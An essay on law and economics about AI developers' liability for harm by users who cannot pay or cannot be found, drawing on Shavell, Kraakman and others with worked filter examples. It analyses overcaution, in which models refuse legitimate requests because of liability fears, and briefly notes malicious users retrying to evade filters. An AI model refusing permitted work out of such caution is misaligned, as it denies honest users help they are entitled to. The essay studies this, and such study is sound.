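# Liability of AI developers for harm by users who cannot pay or cannot be found

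## Insolvent users, anonymous users and gatekeepers

Developer liability for harm by users is an AI company's legal responsibility for damage that other people do with its system. A swindler may use AI to imitate a daughter's voice and empty her father's bank account. A careless programmer may let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) wipe strangers' files. The user is the obvious person to pay in both cases, but he may own almost nothing, be dead or in prison, or never be identified. The developer is then often the only party that can be found and can pay. Whether courts and legislatures should make it pay depends largely on how it would respond. It might invest in safety measures that are worth their cost, or it might turn away and report people who meant no harm. Economists and lawyers developed much of the relevant theory in the 1980s, with power stations, motorists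 and accountants in mind.

### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets a person who suffers harm sue whoever caused it for money, known as damages. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them deters harm by giving people a reason to prevent accidents. A measure can serve one of these purposes without the other. For example, insurance that the victim buys for herself compensates her without making anyone else more careful, and a fine paid to the state may deter the injurer but gives the victim nothing.

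Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm he causes, however careful he was. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less than due care, the level of precaution the law requires. Economic models usually set due care at the level that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident times the harm it would cause. An injurer who can pay in full has a reason to take that much care under either rule, because strict liability makes him bear both costs and negligence frees him from liability once he has taken due care.

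Strict liability and negligence differ in their effect on the activity level, meaning how much of a risky thing people do rather than how carefully they do it. A motorist can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Strict liability gives him a reason to consider both, because he pays even for accidents that careful driving fails to prevent. Under negligence, a careful motorist owes nothing for those accidents and so may drive too much. Shavell (1986) notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this tendency exists even among injurers with ample money.

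### The user who cannot pay

Shavell wrote mainly about injurers who cannot pay everything they owe. He called them "judgment-proof", a term some lawyers reserve for people with no assets at all. In his opening example, an injurer with $30,000 faces liability of $100,000. The injurer will treat the accident as if he were liable for only $30,000, because he loses the same sum either way.

The formal version needs four quantities. Let x be the injurer's spending on care, counted in dollars even when it consists of time and attention. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, though by less with each further dollar. Let h be the harm if an accident happens, and y the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer picks the x that minimises

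x + p(x)h.

At that point the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Now put the injurer under strict liability, and suppose that he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about averages. If y is smaller than h, he can never lose more than y, and he minimises

x + p(x)y.

When an injurer cannot pay for all the harm he might cause, each dollar he spends on care protects him against a smaller loss, so he spends less. Shavell proved that an injurer takes no care at all below some level of assets, and that above it his care rises with his wealth. A negligence rule reduces the problem in this basic model, because an injurer who takes due care is not liable.

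An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. A self-employed programmer lets an AI agent run commands on a network that many businesses share. If the agent goes wrong, the other businesses lose $1,000,000, but the programmer has only $30,000 to pay them. By reading the agent's commands before they run, he can cut the probability of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected loss to society by $15,000 (1.5% of $1,000,000), but his own expected loss by only $450 (1.5% of $30,000). If an afternoon of checking costs him $1,000 in lost work, he will skip it because it costs him more than it saves him.

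He will also use the agent too often. Without the check, his expected payment is 2% of $30,000, so any job that brings him more than $600 looks worth doing. Even with the check, the true cost of the job is $6,000, made up of $1,000 of his time and $5,000 of remaining expected harm. He will therefore take jobs that bring him between $600 and $6,000, all of which he should turn down. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant only because it cannot lose more than its assets.

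### The user who cannot be found

Some injurers could pay but never have to, because nobody identifies or catches them. Summers (1983) named this problem in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*. For years afterwards, writers treated it as the same thing as insolvency. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, working paper, 2005) separated the two. Insolvency caps what an injurer pays at the value of his assets. The chance of disappearing reduces his expected payment by the same proportion whatever the size of the harm. If victims identify a rich injurer one time in five, he expects to pay a fifth of the harm.

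Many users are both hard to find and unable to pay in full. Zittrain (2006) writes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that people who posted defamatory messages in the early days of online services were hard to find and probably judgment-proof, and that questions of third-party liability followed quickly. In the programmer's case, a 20% chance of identification reduces the private value of the check from $450 to $90. The table shows the possible combinations under strict liability, with the check still costing $1,000.

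| The user | What the check saves him | Smallest gain for which he takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always identified | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Can pay in full, identified one time in five | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Has $30,000, always identified | $450 | $600 |
| Has $30,000, identified one time in five | $90 | $120 |

The rich but elusive programmer still makes the check, because $3,000 exceeds $1,000, though he takes on too many jobs. Poverty does more damage than anonymity in this example only because of the numbers chosen. A user with $30,000 would behave the same way as a user with unlimited money and a 3% chance of being caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan agree that a cap on liability and a proportional cut in it can have the same effect in the basic model, where care affects only the probability of an accident.

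Insolvent users and users who are hard to find have different incentives when a precaution limits the size of the harm. Suppose that a backup would halve the loss from $1,000,000 to $500,000 and leave its probability at 2%. Society's expected gain is $10,000. The rich user whom victims find one time in five gains $2,000 in expectation, so he has some reason to make the backup. The user with $30,000 gains nothing, since he would lose everything he owns in either case. Liability therefore gives an insolvent user no reason to reduce a harm that would still exceed his assets. This matters a good deal for AI, because its worst misuses could hurt many people at once.

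When a nearly insolvent injurer pays for a safeguard, he spends money that his victims might otherwise have collected. Because they bear part of the cost, he may even buy too much. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that when precautions cost money, the effects of insolvency and disappearance can partly offset each other. This seems unlikely to apply to many chatbot users, whose precautions mostly take time and attention.

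Different remedies also work for insolvent and anonymous users. If victims find a solvent injurer one time in five, a court can multiply the damages by five to restore the full expected payment. Multiplying damages against a man who has only $30,000 and already owes more than that does not increase what he pays. Better tracing does little when the user is already known but has no money. A user who dies in an attack belongs mostly with the insolvent, because victims can sue his estate but can collect only from what he left.

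### Careless users and malicious ones

For the programmer in the example, harm is an unintended 2% risk. He chooses how much care to take, and weaker liability makes him take less. A malicious user intends the harm and chooses whether to act at all. Any care he takes goes into making the crime succeed.

The usual economic account of this choice is Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a rational offender acts when his gain exceeds the expected sanction. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, a Chicago law dissertation, examines what follows when the offender is poor. A fine cannot exceed what he has, so the state cannot save on policing by setting huge fines and catching few people, as it could in theory. It must either use prison or catch more people, and both are expensive. A would-be attacker with $30,000 and a 20% chance of being caught faces an expected loss of at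 most $6,000 from civil damages, even if he plans a million dollars' worth of harm. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent for most people, but not for someone who intends to die.

Careless and malicious users also respond differently to a developer's safeguards. A warning before a dangerous command, or a request to confirm it, may be enough to prevent a careless user's mistake, and he has no reason to evade it. A malicious user will look for a way around it or for another supplier. Evidence that a safeguard reduces accidents is therefore weak evidence that it stops crimes.

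### Shavell's remedies

Shavell ended his article with policies that might improve the incentives of people who cannot pay, and found a weakness in each. Compulsory liability insurance charges the injurer a premium equal to the expected harm, so he engages in the activity only when it is worth that much to him. But if the insurer cannot observe his care, he may be less careful than he was without insurance. A minimum-assets rule bars anyone whose wealth falls below a set level, which excludes too many. For example, an accident at a chemical plant might cost several million dollars while the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule that requires $2 million in assets would exclude firms that were willing to pay the $100,000.

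Direct safety regulation orders precautions in advance, so it does not depend on whether the injurer can pay damages. Its value depends on how much the regulator knows, and an injurer who complies still pays nothing for the harm that remains, so he may do too much of the activity. Criminal law can deter people who have no money to lose, but prosecuting and imprisoning them burdens society.

The remaining option is to extend liability to a third party with some relationship to the injurer. Shavell had in mind employers held liable for their employees and shareholders held liable for their company. He required that the third party have assets of its own at stake and be able to control what the injurer does. A large AI developer plainly meets the first condition for most harms that one user can cause, but whether it meets the second is disputed.

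Several other remedies would also depend on the developer. A law could require every user of a powerful AI system to carry insurance or show that he owns property. Anonymous users would ignore the requirement unless someone checked that they met it before opening their accounts, and the natural party to check is the company that opens the accounts. Victims could be compensated without the developer, however. Shavell points to drivers who insure themselves against uninsured motorists and to public funds that pay unsatisfied judgments. Since arrangements like these could compensate victims, the case for holding developers liable has to rest largely on deterrence.

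### From employers to gatekeepers

The oldest form of third-party liability is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) surveys its economics. The standard argument is that an insolvent employee has too little at stake to be careful, and if only he is liable, his employer has little reason to urge care upon him. If the employer must pay, it will train, supervise and dismiss workers. Even an employer that cannot influence its workers' care will bear the cost of accidents and so run the business on a smaller scale. The argument is stronger the more a worker's potential liability exceeds his assets. It is weaker when the employer cannot observe him, and Kraakman cites Alan Sykes's warning that shifting liability to such an employer may even reduce safety, because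 the worker no longer fears being held liable himself. This risk is small when the worker is penniless, since he had little to lose in the first place.

Unlike an employer, a developer cannot set its users' tasks or dock their pay, and it does not own what they produce, but it can stop serving them. Kraakman built a theory around that power in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor are its main beneficiaries, but who might be able to prevent it. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who are "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers." An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a fraudulent sale of shares, because the seller needs the signature. A gatekeeper can deter misconduct by threatening to withhold a service, as an employer can by threatening dismissal.

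Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers by how they work. A bouncer keeps out people who look suspect on a simple test. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with the client, learns his business, and watches and influences what he does. Zittrain also lists the whistleblower, who alerts the authorities. Reporting differs from refusing service because a whistleblower may keep serving the suspect while the police decide what to do.

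AI developers can act as both bouncers and chaperones. A company acts as a bouncer when it checks a customer's identity, demands a payment card, refuses accounts from certain countries or bans someone who has broken its rules. These measures are cheap to apply, but they depend on knowing something about the person, so they don't stop a new customer who has no record of misconduct and intends harm. To act as a chaperone, the company can use classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden, to block a single exchange. It can also monitor use over weeks to find a pattern that no single message reveals. Staff can then read the conversation and decide whether to warn the user or, acting as a bouncer again, close the account.

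Chaperoning is harder for an AI developer than for lawyers and accountants, who already know their clients' affairs and the rules that govern them. It is easier than for the operator of an online bulletin board, who, Zittrain observed, would have had to judge the truth of endlessly varied messages from strangers. If the user works through the developer's servers, the developer has a record of the conversation, half of which its own system wrote. But it usually does not know whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist or someone planning a poisoning. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody may download and run, the relationship ends at the download. The developer can refuse to publish such a model, but after publication it can neither chaperone users nor turn them away.

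### Kraakman's four conditions

A company is not necessarily a good target for liability just because it can refuse service. Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes in full. First, the misconduct must be serious and of a kind "that practicable penalties cannot deter." Second, private incentives for gatekeeping must be missing or inadequate. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers prefer or what alternatives the market offers them. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, such as when new duties damage a gatekeeper's relations with its honest customers.

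Insolvent and anonymous users largely meet the first condition if the harm is grave. A bank that misuses an AI system to cheat its borrowers does not meet it, because the borrowers can find the bank and the bank can pay.

The condition about private incentives is more doubtful. Huang explains that auditors have a strong commercial reason to be strict. Investors trust the clients of a reputable auditor, so those clients can raise money more cheaply and the auditor can charge them for it. Chatbot subscribers, by contrast, are not paying to protect strangers and may resent the refusals that come with that protection. Developers fear scandal and regulation, so they probably have some incentive to be strict, but nothing in the market ties that incentive to the size of the harm.

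Reliability is the hardest condition to satisfy against people who mean harm. Kraakman wrote in his 1998 survey that, for intentional wrongs, much depends on how easily the wrongdoer can bypass an honest gatekeeper and find what he needs elsewhere. Refusal stops him if every supplier of a dangerous capability screens its customers, but only delays him briefly if one supplier does not. Competition between gatekeepers can make matters worse. Huang describes two rivals who both start out checking customers to an efficient degree. Each then gains by being slightly stricter than the other, because wrongdoers will move to the less strict one, and both end up checking more than is worthwhile.

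Whether a gatekeeper that can act will do so depends partly on who pays it. An audit firm may depend on a handful of large clients and hesitate to offend them. Huang doubts that banks offering basic deposit accounts face much of this conflict, because each customer brings in a small, standard sum. A monthly chatbot subscription is similar. The developer loses very little by cancelling one, so it is more willing to act on a suspicion, including a poorly founded one.

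A firm that looks harder for wrongdoing prevents some of it, but also gathers evidence against itself about the rest. Kraakman credits Jennifer Arlen with showing that strict corporate liability can for this reason lead firms to monitor too little, or not at all. The same could happen to a developer whose flagged conversations are used against it in court. Anonymity may further weaken the incentive to monitor, since, as Huang notes, a gatekeeper's own risk of liability falls when the authorities identify fewer wrongdoers. The relatives of a known but penniless attacker can often learn from his phone or account which chatbot he used. The victim of an untraceable fraudster may never find out which company's system wrote the messages, and so may not know which developer to sue. Shifting liability from user to developer therefore works better when the user cannot pay than when the user cannot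 be found.

### Tuch's objection

In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), the law professor Andrew Tuch questions the case for holding gatekeepers such as law firms, investment banks and accountants liable for their clients' wrongs. He begins with familiar faults. Gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongs, they depend on the clients they are supposed to police, and when several work on one transaction they leave gaps and duplicate one another's efforts. His more basic objection is that defenders of gatekeeper liability bear the burden of proof. Because it supplements the liability of the wrongdoers, they must show that the two together deter wrongs at lower cost than the alternatives would. This depends on "numerous complex conditions that cannot be easily established," and Tuch expects policymakers who are wary of new liability to remain unpersuaded.

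Tuch still supports, with amendments, a proposal that would have gatekeepers report suspicious clients to a regulator in return for a degree of immunity. His objection to gatekeeper liability also has less force where the wrongdoer has no assets or cannot be found. He compares gatekeeper liability with the direct liability of individuals and companies, which is a serious alternative when the wrongdoer is a corporation with offices and assets. Direct liability is close to useless against an anonymous extortionist, so the case for holding a developer liable is easier to make there. Safety regulation remains an alternative, however, and the doubts about reliability and the cost of detection are questions of fact that users' insolvency does not settle.

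Even if a developer met every condition for gatekeeper liability, the form of that liability would still be undecided. As Huang points out, Kraakman's framework helps to choose the gatekeeper but offers little guidance on whether it should be strictly liable or liable only for negligence, how much it should pay, or whether it should have to block suspects or report them.

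## How liability changes a developer's choice of safeguards

A developer that must pay for its users' wrongs can try to get better at telling wrongdoers from honest users, or it can refuse more of both. Its choice depends on how much a refusal and a harm each cost it, and the liability rule sets the cost of a harm. The following example illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

### A million requests

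Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests to find security flaws in computer code. These requests are dual-use, because the same answer helps one person repair the code and another break into it. Legitimate users send 999,000 of them, and each answer to these users is worth $2.00, of which the developer keeps $0.20 and users and other people get $1.80. The other 1,000 are malicious, and each one the model answers causes $2,000 of expected harm to strangers. The malicious users cannot pay or cannot be found, so a developer that pays damages cannot recover the money from them.

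The developer can answer every request, refuse the whole category, or spend $50,000 on either a light or a heavy filter. The light filter stops 90% of malicious requests and refuses 2% of legitimate ones. The heavy filter stops 99% of malicious requests but refuses 30% of legitimate ones. The first table shows what each option is worth to society.

| Option | Value of legitimate answers | Remaining harm | Filter | Net social value |
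|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No filter | 999,000 × $2 = $1,998,000 | 1,000 × $2,000 = $2,000,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| B. Light filter | 979,020 × $2 = $1,958,040 | 100 × $2,000 = $200,000 | $50,000 | $1,708,040 |
| C. Refuse everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| D. Heavy filter | 699,300 × $2 = $1,398,600 | 10 × $2,000 = $20,000 | $50,000 | $1,328,600 |

The developer's profit is $0.20 for each legitimate answer, minus the cost of the filter and any damages. The next table assumes that malicious users bring in no revenue, that victims recover in full whenever the law entitles them to, and that lawsuits cost nothing. Under a negligence rule, courts correctly treat the light filter as due care.

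| Option | Profit with no liability | Profit under strict liability | Profit under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No filter | $199,800 | −$1,800,200 | −$1,800,200 |
| B. Light filter | $145,804 | −$54,196 | $145,804 |
| C. Refuse everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| D. Heavy filter | $89,860 | $69,860 | $89,860 |

With no liability, the developer answers every request, because a filter would only cost it money. Under negligence, it installs the light filter, which is also the best option for society. Under strict liability, it installs the heavy filter, the only option that still makes a profit.

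Strict liability therefore produces defensive overcaution, in which a developer refuses requests even when the value lost exceeds the harm avoided. The heavy filter prevents $180,000 more harm than the light one, but it also blocks 279,720 more legitimate requests, worth $559,440. The developer would have to pay for all $180,000 of that harm if it used the light filter, but it would lose only $55,944 by choosing the heavy one. If an answer were worth only the $0.20 that the developer keeps, the heavy filter would be best for society too.

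In this example, too much caution is still much better than no safeguards. The heavy filter yields $1,328,600, while the unfiltered model loses $2,000. If strict liability makes developers refuse too many requests, that is a reason to prefer a negligence rule or to correct strict liability in some way, but it is little reason to grant immunity.

The result also depends on how much of the value the developer keeps. If it kept more than about $0.64 of each $2.00, it would choose the light filter even under strict liability. A company that sells a specialised security tool to banks might keep that much, but one that offers a free chatbot to the public almost certainly does not.

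### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence against the many scholars who want strict liability for AI. His argument centers on external benefits, the value that a service creates but its provider does not receive as revenue. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay, and he expects virtually every court to reject that result.

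Another of his examples, closer to the choice between filters, is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the model to withhold this information far more often than is desirable. If it must instead pay only when giving the information was unjustified, its interest matches society's. Ramakrishnan finds a trace of this worry in Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, which contrasts a knowledgeable friend's frankness with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability."

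He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. The maker of a medical-imaging system can list most of the ways people might misuse it. The developer of a model that writes code, answers legal questions and drafts emails cannot do this, so it will struggle to guard or insure against misuse.

A business's inability to pay for the harm it causes is a good reason to close it only when its revenue is a fair measure of its benefit. In an 1880 case about a dangerous machine, an English court said that such a business ought to close. The light filter would fail the court's test, because a strictly liable developer would lose $54,196 by offering a service worth $1,708,040 to society. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, or limited their production, despite their great value to society. He also expects strict liability to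 steer developers away from consumer chatbots and towards business customers, even where the two are otherwise equally profitable.

His case rests on hypothetical users rather than on counts of wrongful refusals, and such counts are easy to misread. The light filter refuses 19,980 legitimate requests and 900 malicious ones, so about 96% of its refusals are mistakes. It is still the best option available, because malicious requests are rare and very harmful. A high proportion of mistaken refusals therefore does not show that a developer is too cautious. Judging that requires knowing what fraction of legitimate requests the model refuses in ordinary use, how valuable those answers would have been, and how much harm the refusals prevented. A test set made up mostly of borderline questions cannot be used to measure the ordinary refusal rate for legitimate requests, because ordinary users ask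 far fewer such questions.

### When the harm is larger

The gap between the developer's interest and society's changes with the expected harm from a malicious request. The next table varies only that number in the example.

| Harm per malicious request | Best for society | Choice under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Light filter | Light filter |
| $2,000 | Light filter | Heavy filter |
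| $7,000 | Heavy filter | Heavy filter |
| $10,000 | Heavy filter | Refuse everything |
| $150,000 | Refuse everything | Refuse everything |

Under strict liability, the developer refuses too much when the harm is between about $622 and $6,216, and again when it is between about $8,986 and $134,860. In the higher range, the harm that gets past even the heavy filter exceeds the developer's small revenue, so the developer withdraws a service that is still worth having. If the harm is $10,000, offering the service with the heavy filter would lose the developer $10,140, although society would gain $1,248,600.

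Some advocates of strict liability would confine it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The table gives this idea some support, since a strictly liable developer rightly refuses when the potential harm is extreme. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the boundary. A model that can attack a power grid without human help is plainly dangerous, but it is much less clear how a court should classify a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code. He thinks a court could distinguish these abilities only by weighing their risks and benefits, as it would under negligence anyway.

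He also points out that a dangerous ability can become more useful as it spreads. Once many attackers have models that find security flaws, defenders need them too, and releasing another such model may prevent more attacks than it enables. A rule that counts only the attacks would become less suitable over time. This reply is stronger for computer security, where defenders can use the same answers to repair their systems, than for pathogens, where a design for a new disease helps defenders much less.

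### Can a subsidy correct strict liability?

Shavell considered external benefits before the current debate about AI. His *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) describes a firm that blasts rock for building sites. Each job causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to people who do not pay the firm, so the firm should pay a net $4,000. Under strict liability alone, the firm pays $5,000 and blasts too little, while under negligence a careful firm pays nothing and blasts too much. Strict liability combined with a subsidy of $1,000 a job gives the right charge.

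Shavell accepts that, without the subsidy, either rule may be better, with greater harm favoring strict liability and greater external benefits favoring negligence. In the invented example, the light filter gives people other than the developer benefits of about $1.76 million, nearly nine times the remaining harm. By Shavell's reasoning, the case for negligence is strong there unless someone pays the subsidy.

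Law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, sides with Shavell and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the forms of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan answers that nobody could measure the benefits of a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also argues that even a generous subsidy for development would not weaken the developer's reason to refuse a request that might lead to a lawsuit.

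The example supports his claim about grants. If the strictly liable developer receives $1,000,000 whatever it does, its profit is $945,804 with the light filter and $1,069,860 with the heavy one, so it still chooses the heavy filter by the same margin. If it receives $0.45 for every legitimate request it answers, each wrongful refusal costs it $0.65 instead of $0.20, and it switches to the light filter. If that payment rises to $1.80, the developer's profit equals the net social value under every option.

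Shavell's claim is sound in principle, because his subsidy, which the state pays for each blasting job, works like the payment per answer. Grants and prizes for AI development do not have the same effect unless they are tied to particular kinds of answer. That would be hard to arrange, because officials would have to decide how much more an answer about network security benefits outsiders than a birthday poem does, and developers could earn money by generating their own requests. Ramakrishnan expects no legislature to enact such a scheme soon and is not sure that one should.

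The government could instead pay part of the damages. If it covered 80%, the developer would earn $105,804 with the light filter and $85,860 with the heavy one, so it would correctly choose the light one. In this example, the developer makes the correct choice whenever it bears between about 3% and 31% of the harm. Ramakrishnan observes that a subsidy paid after the harm amounts to a public compensation scheme, and he sees no reason to make victims sue a developer before they can claim from the scheme.

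The same arithmetic applies when victims can trace only one harm in five to the developer. Poor tracing normally weakens deterrence too much, but here it would happen to offset the developer's failure to count the benefits to others. A court could not rely on this coincidence, because the fraction of traced harms that produces the right offset depends on values the court does not know.

### Mistakes by courts

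For negligence to produce the best outcome, courts must know what due care is and recognise it when they see it. Suppose that a court wrongly holds a careful developer liable for the remaining harm in a fraction q of cases, whichever filter it uses. The developer then expects to earn

$145,804 − $200,000q

with the light filter and

$89,860 − $20,000q

with the heavy one. The two are equal when q is about 0.31. If courts make this mistake more often than that, the developer moves to the heavy filter, as it would under strict liability. It makes the same move if courts mistakenly set due care at the heavy filter.

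Legal fees can push a developer toward the heavy filter even when courts make no mistakes. The light filter lets through ten times as many malicious requests, so if the developer spends more than about $622 successfully defending itself for every $2,000 of harm, the heavy filter again becomes more profitable. A negligence rule under which careful developers always win, but only after long and expensive trials, may therefore lead them to refuse as many requests as strict liability would.

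Ramakrishnan acknowledges that error, legal fees and pressure to settle may make negligence liability too severe. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early, either by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care or by finding that no reasonable jury could call it careless. Courts have long done this for other sellers. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that customers hold valid driving licences, even though some customers will drive badly. Ramakrishnan wants judges to be able to limit AI developers' liability where it would suppress valuable services, but he does not want developers in general to have the same immunity as car dealers. He argues that strict liability gives judges fewer established ways to set such limits.

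Mistakes in the developer's favour do less damage in this example. The light filter reduces the developer's profit by only $53,996, while an unfiltered model causes $2,000,000 of harm. A developer that expected to pay even 3% of that harm would install the filter. A small chance of liability may therefore be enough to make a developer take a cheap precaution against a large harm.

A developer that is liable only for negligence could install the filter that courts expect and neglect precautions that are harder for them to check. Shavell notes that a blasting firm's safety depends on how it trains its workers, judges the rock and places the charges, and that a court can check only some of this. A strictly liable firm has a reason to get all of it right, because it pays for accidents regardless of what the court can see. Much of an AI developer's care is similarly hard to observe, including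 the examples it uses to train a filter, the time its staff spend on flagged conversations and the speed with which its engineers respond to a new way round the safeguards.

Weil argues more broadly that negligence law judges precautions, and so cannot hold a developer liable for releasing a model whose dangers nobody yet knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees that the law is limited in this way. Courts have held that drug companies have a duty not to sell a medicine that is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, a judge remarked that if people could not play on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play there at all. If Ramakrishnan is right, a court applying negligence could find that even the heavy filter was not enough and that the developer should have refused the whole category.

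### Customers who look alike

Liability also affects price, which changes who uses the service. In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) examines gatekeepers that serve both law-abiding clients and wrongdoers. A gatekeeper that expects to pay for its clients' wrongs will charge more, and Hamdani warns that the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding clients.

Suppose that, in the example, no filter existed and a strictly liable developer tried to recover its $2,000,000 in damages by adding $2.00 to the price of every request. Honest users would leave, because they gain at most $1.80 from an answer at the old price, but a thief who hopes to steal thousands would stay. As honest users left, the developer would have to spread the damages over fewer requests and raise the price further, until the service closed.

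Hamdani also recognises that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, and monitoring reduces the harm left to pay for. With the light filter, the remaining harm is about $0.20 per answer, which honest users could pay and still gain. Under negligence, a careful developer would not need to charge them this amount, because the victims would bear the remaining loss.

If users will pay about $0.45 more for each answer, the strictly liable developer keeps enough of the value to choose the light filter. Whether it can charge that much depends on competition, how many people use the service for free, and how much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. For instance, a bank's depositors benefit when a programmer uses a chatbot to repair the bank's software, but they don't pay for the chatbot.

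The example also assumes that malicious users do not adapt to the filters, but unlike careless users, they look for ways around a safeguard. Suppose that half of the malicious users stopped by a filter get through on a second attempt. The light filter then lets through 550 malicious requests and the heavy one 505. A strictly liable developer would lose more than $900,000 with either filter, so it would refuse the whole category, even though the light filter would still produce $808,040 of net social value. Strict liability for harm by malicious users can therefore lead a developer to end a useful service when strict liability for harm by careless users would only lead it to improve the service.

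Bargaining might avoid some of this waste. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people could negotiate without cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement whoever was initially liable. A user whom the heavy filter wrongly refuses loses $1.80, so he would pay up to that amount to prove that his purpose was honest. OpenAI's programme of February 2026, which Ramakrishnan cites, comes close to this bargain by letting users verify their identity before using models for high-risk security work. Verification is a small burden for a professional who makes thousands of requests but a large one for a student who makes one.

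A developer cannot bargain over liability in advance with every stranger whom a user might attack. A contract requiring the user to repay any damages helps little, because the promise is worthless when the user has no money or has given a false name. So the law's initial choice of who pays matters more in cases of serious misuse than in ordinary disputes between a company and its customers.

Potential victims can take precautions too, and under strict liability they may take fewer because somebody else will pay. Shavell considers this a minor problem when the danger is physical injury, since people do not want to be hurt even if they will be compensated. He makes an exception for risks that fall mainly on property, and much AI-assisted fraud and hacking fits that exception. A court can reduce the damages awarded to a business that never updated its software, but it will rarely discover that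 an employee was a little careless about checking an unusual invoice.

### A better filter or a stricter threshold

The light and heavy filters cost the same, and they could be one program with two settings. A typical classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which the model refuses. Lowering that threshold costs almost nothing and takes no skill, but it stops more legitimate requests as well as more malicious ones. To stop more malicious requests and fewer legitimate ones, the developer has to build a classifier that separates the two more accurately, which takes research, data and staff.

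Suppose the developer could pay for a better filter that stops 99% of malicious requests and refuses only 2% of legitimate ones. It would prevent $180,000 more harm than the light filter, so society should be willing to pay up to that amount for it. With no liability, the developer would pay nothing. It would also pay nothing under negligence as long as courts accepted the light filter as due care, because it would not be liable for the harm that the better filter prevents. Under strict liability it would pay up to $55,944, the amount it would gain by turning away fewer legitimate customers than it does with the heavy filter.

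This can reverse the ranking of the two rules. If the better filter costs an extra $40,000, a strictly liable developer buys it and society gains $1,848,040, compared with $1,708,040 under negligence, where the developer keeps the light filter. Negligence would do equally well if courts knew that the better filter existed and required it, but they may not learn of an invention that no developer has yet had a reason to make. If the improvement costs an extra $100,000, the developer doesn't buy it under either rule, although it is worth the money. A strictly liable developer goes back to the heavy filter, which is worse for society than the light filter used under negligence.

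Strict liability therefore encourages developers both to research better classifiers and to refuse more requests. Which they choose depends partly on the cost of the research. A developer can spread that cost over many categories of request and several years, which favours research. A small company that needs to limit its liability next month is more likely to lower its threshold for refusing requests.

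Huang draws a similar distinction between the intensity of a precaution and its accuracy, using traps and guard dogs. A homeowner can get a fiercer dog to deter burglars, or take care that the dog doesn't bite innocent people. He has a reason to take that care if he must compensate the innocent people it bites. An AI developer has much less reason to avoid wrongly refusing users, because they can seldom sue and each wrongful refusal costs the developer only $0.20 in the example. Where screening harms third parties, Huang recommends reducing the amount of gatekeeper liability or moving towards a negligence rule.

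Developers also have options between fully answering a query and refusing it. According to Ramakrishnan, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics. An honest user then loses only part of the value of an answer, and a malicious one gets less help. Wrongly suspecting a user does less harm under arrangements like this, so a developer can justify acting on weaker evidence.

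In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject a broad shield against liability for online platforms. They argue that the economic case for immunity fails once it accounts for AI systems that can detect harmful conduct, wrongdoers who cannot pay, and harm to people outside the platform. A more accurate filter illustrates the point about detection. It lets a developer prevent more harm for each honest user turned away, which weakens the argument that liability would make developers too cautious.

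### Looking for risks

The example assumes that the developer knows how many requests are malicious and how much harm they do. In practice the developer has to find out, and Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage it from trying. Testing, like monitoring, can produce evidence against the developer. The results may help a victim prove that the product caused his injury. They may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages (sums beyond compensation that punish especially bad conduct).

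He compares this with litigation over toxic substances, where a manufacturer could rationally decide it was safer not to test. Regulators in many industries counteract this temptation by requiring tests and reports, but American AI developers face much weaker requirements. Society also relies unusually heavily on these companies to understand the danger, because they employ many of the leading experts and control the most advanced models.

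Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims would have less use for the company's internal records because they would not need to prove fault. But juries would still award more to the victims of a company that acted knowingly, and victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the developer, because it would have to pay whenever victims proved causation.

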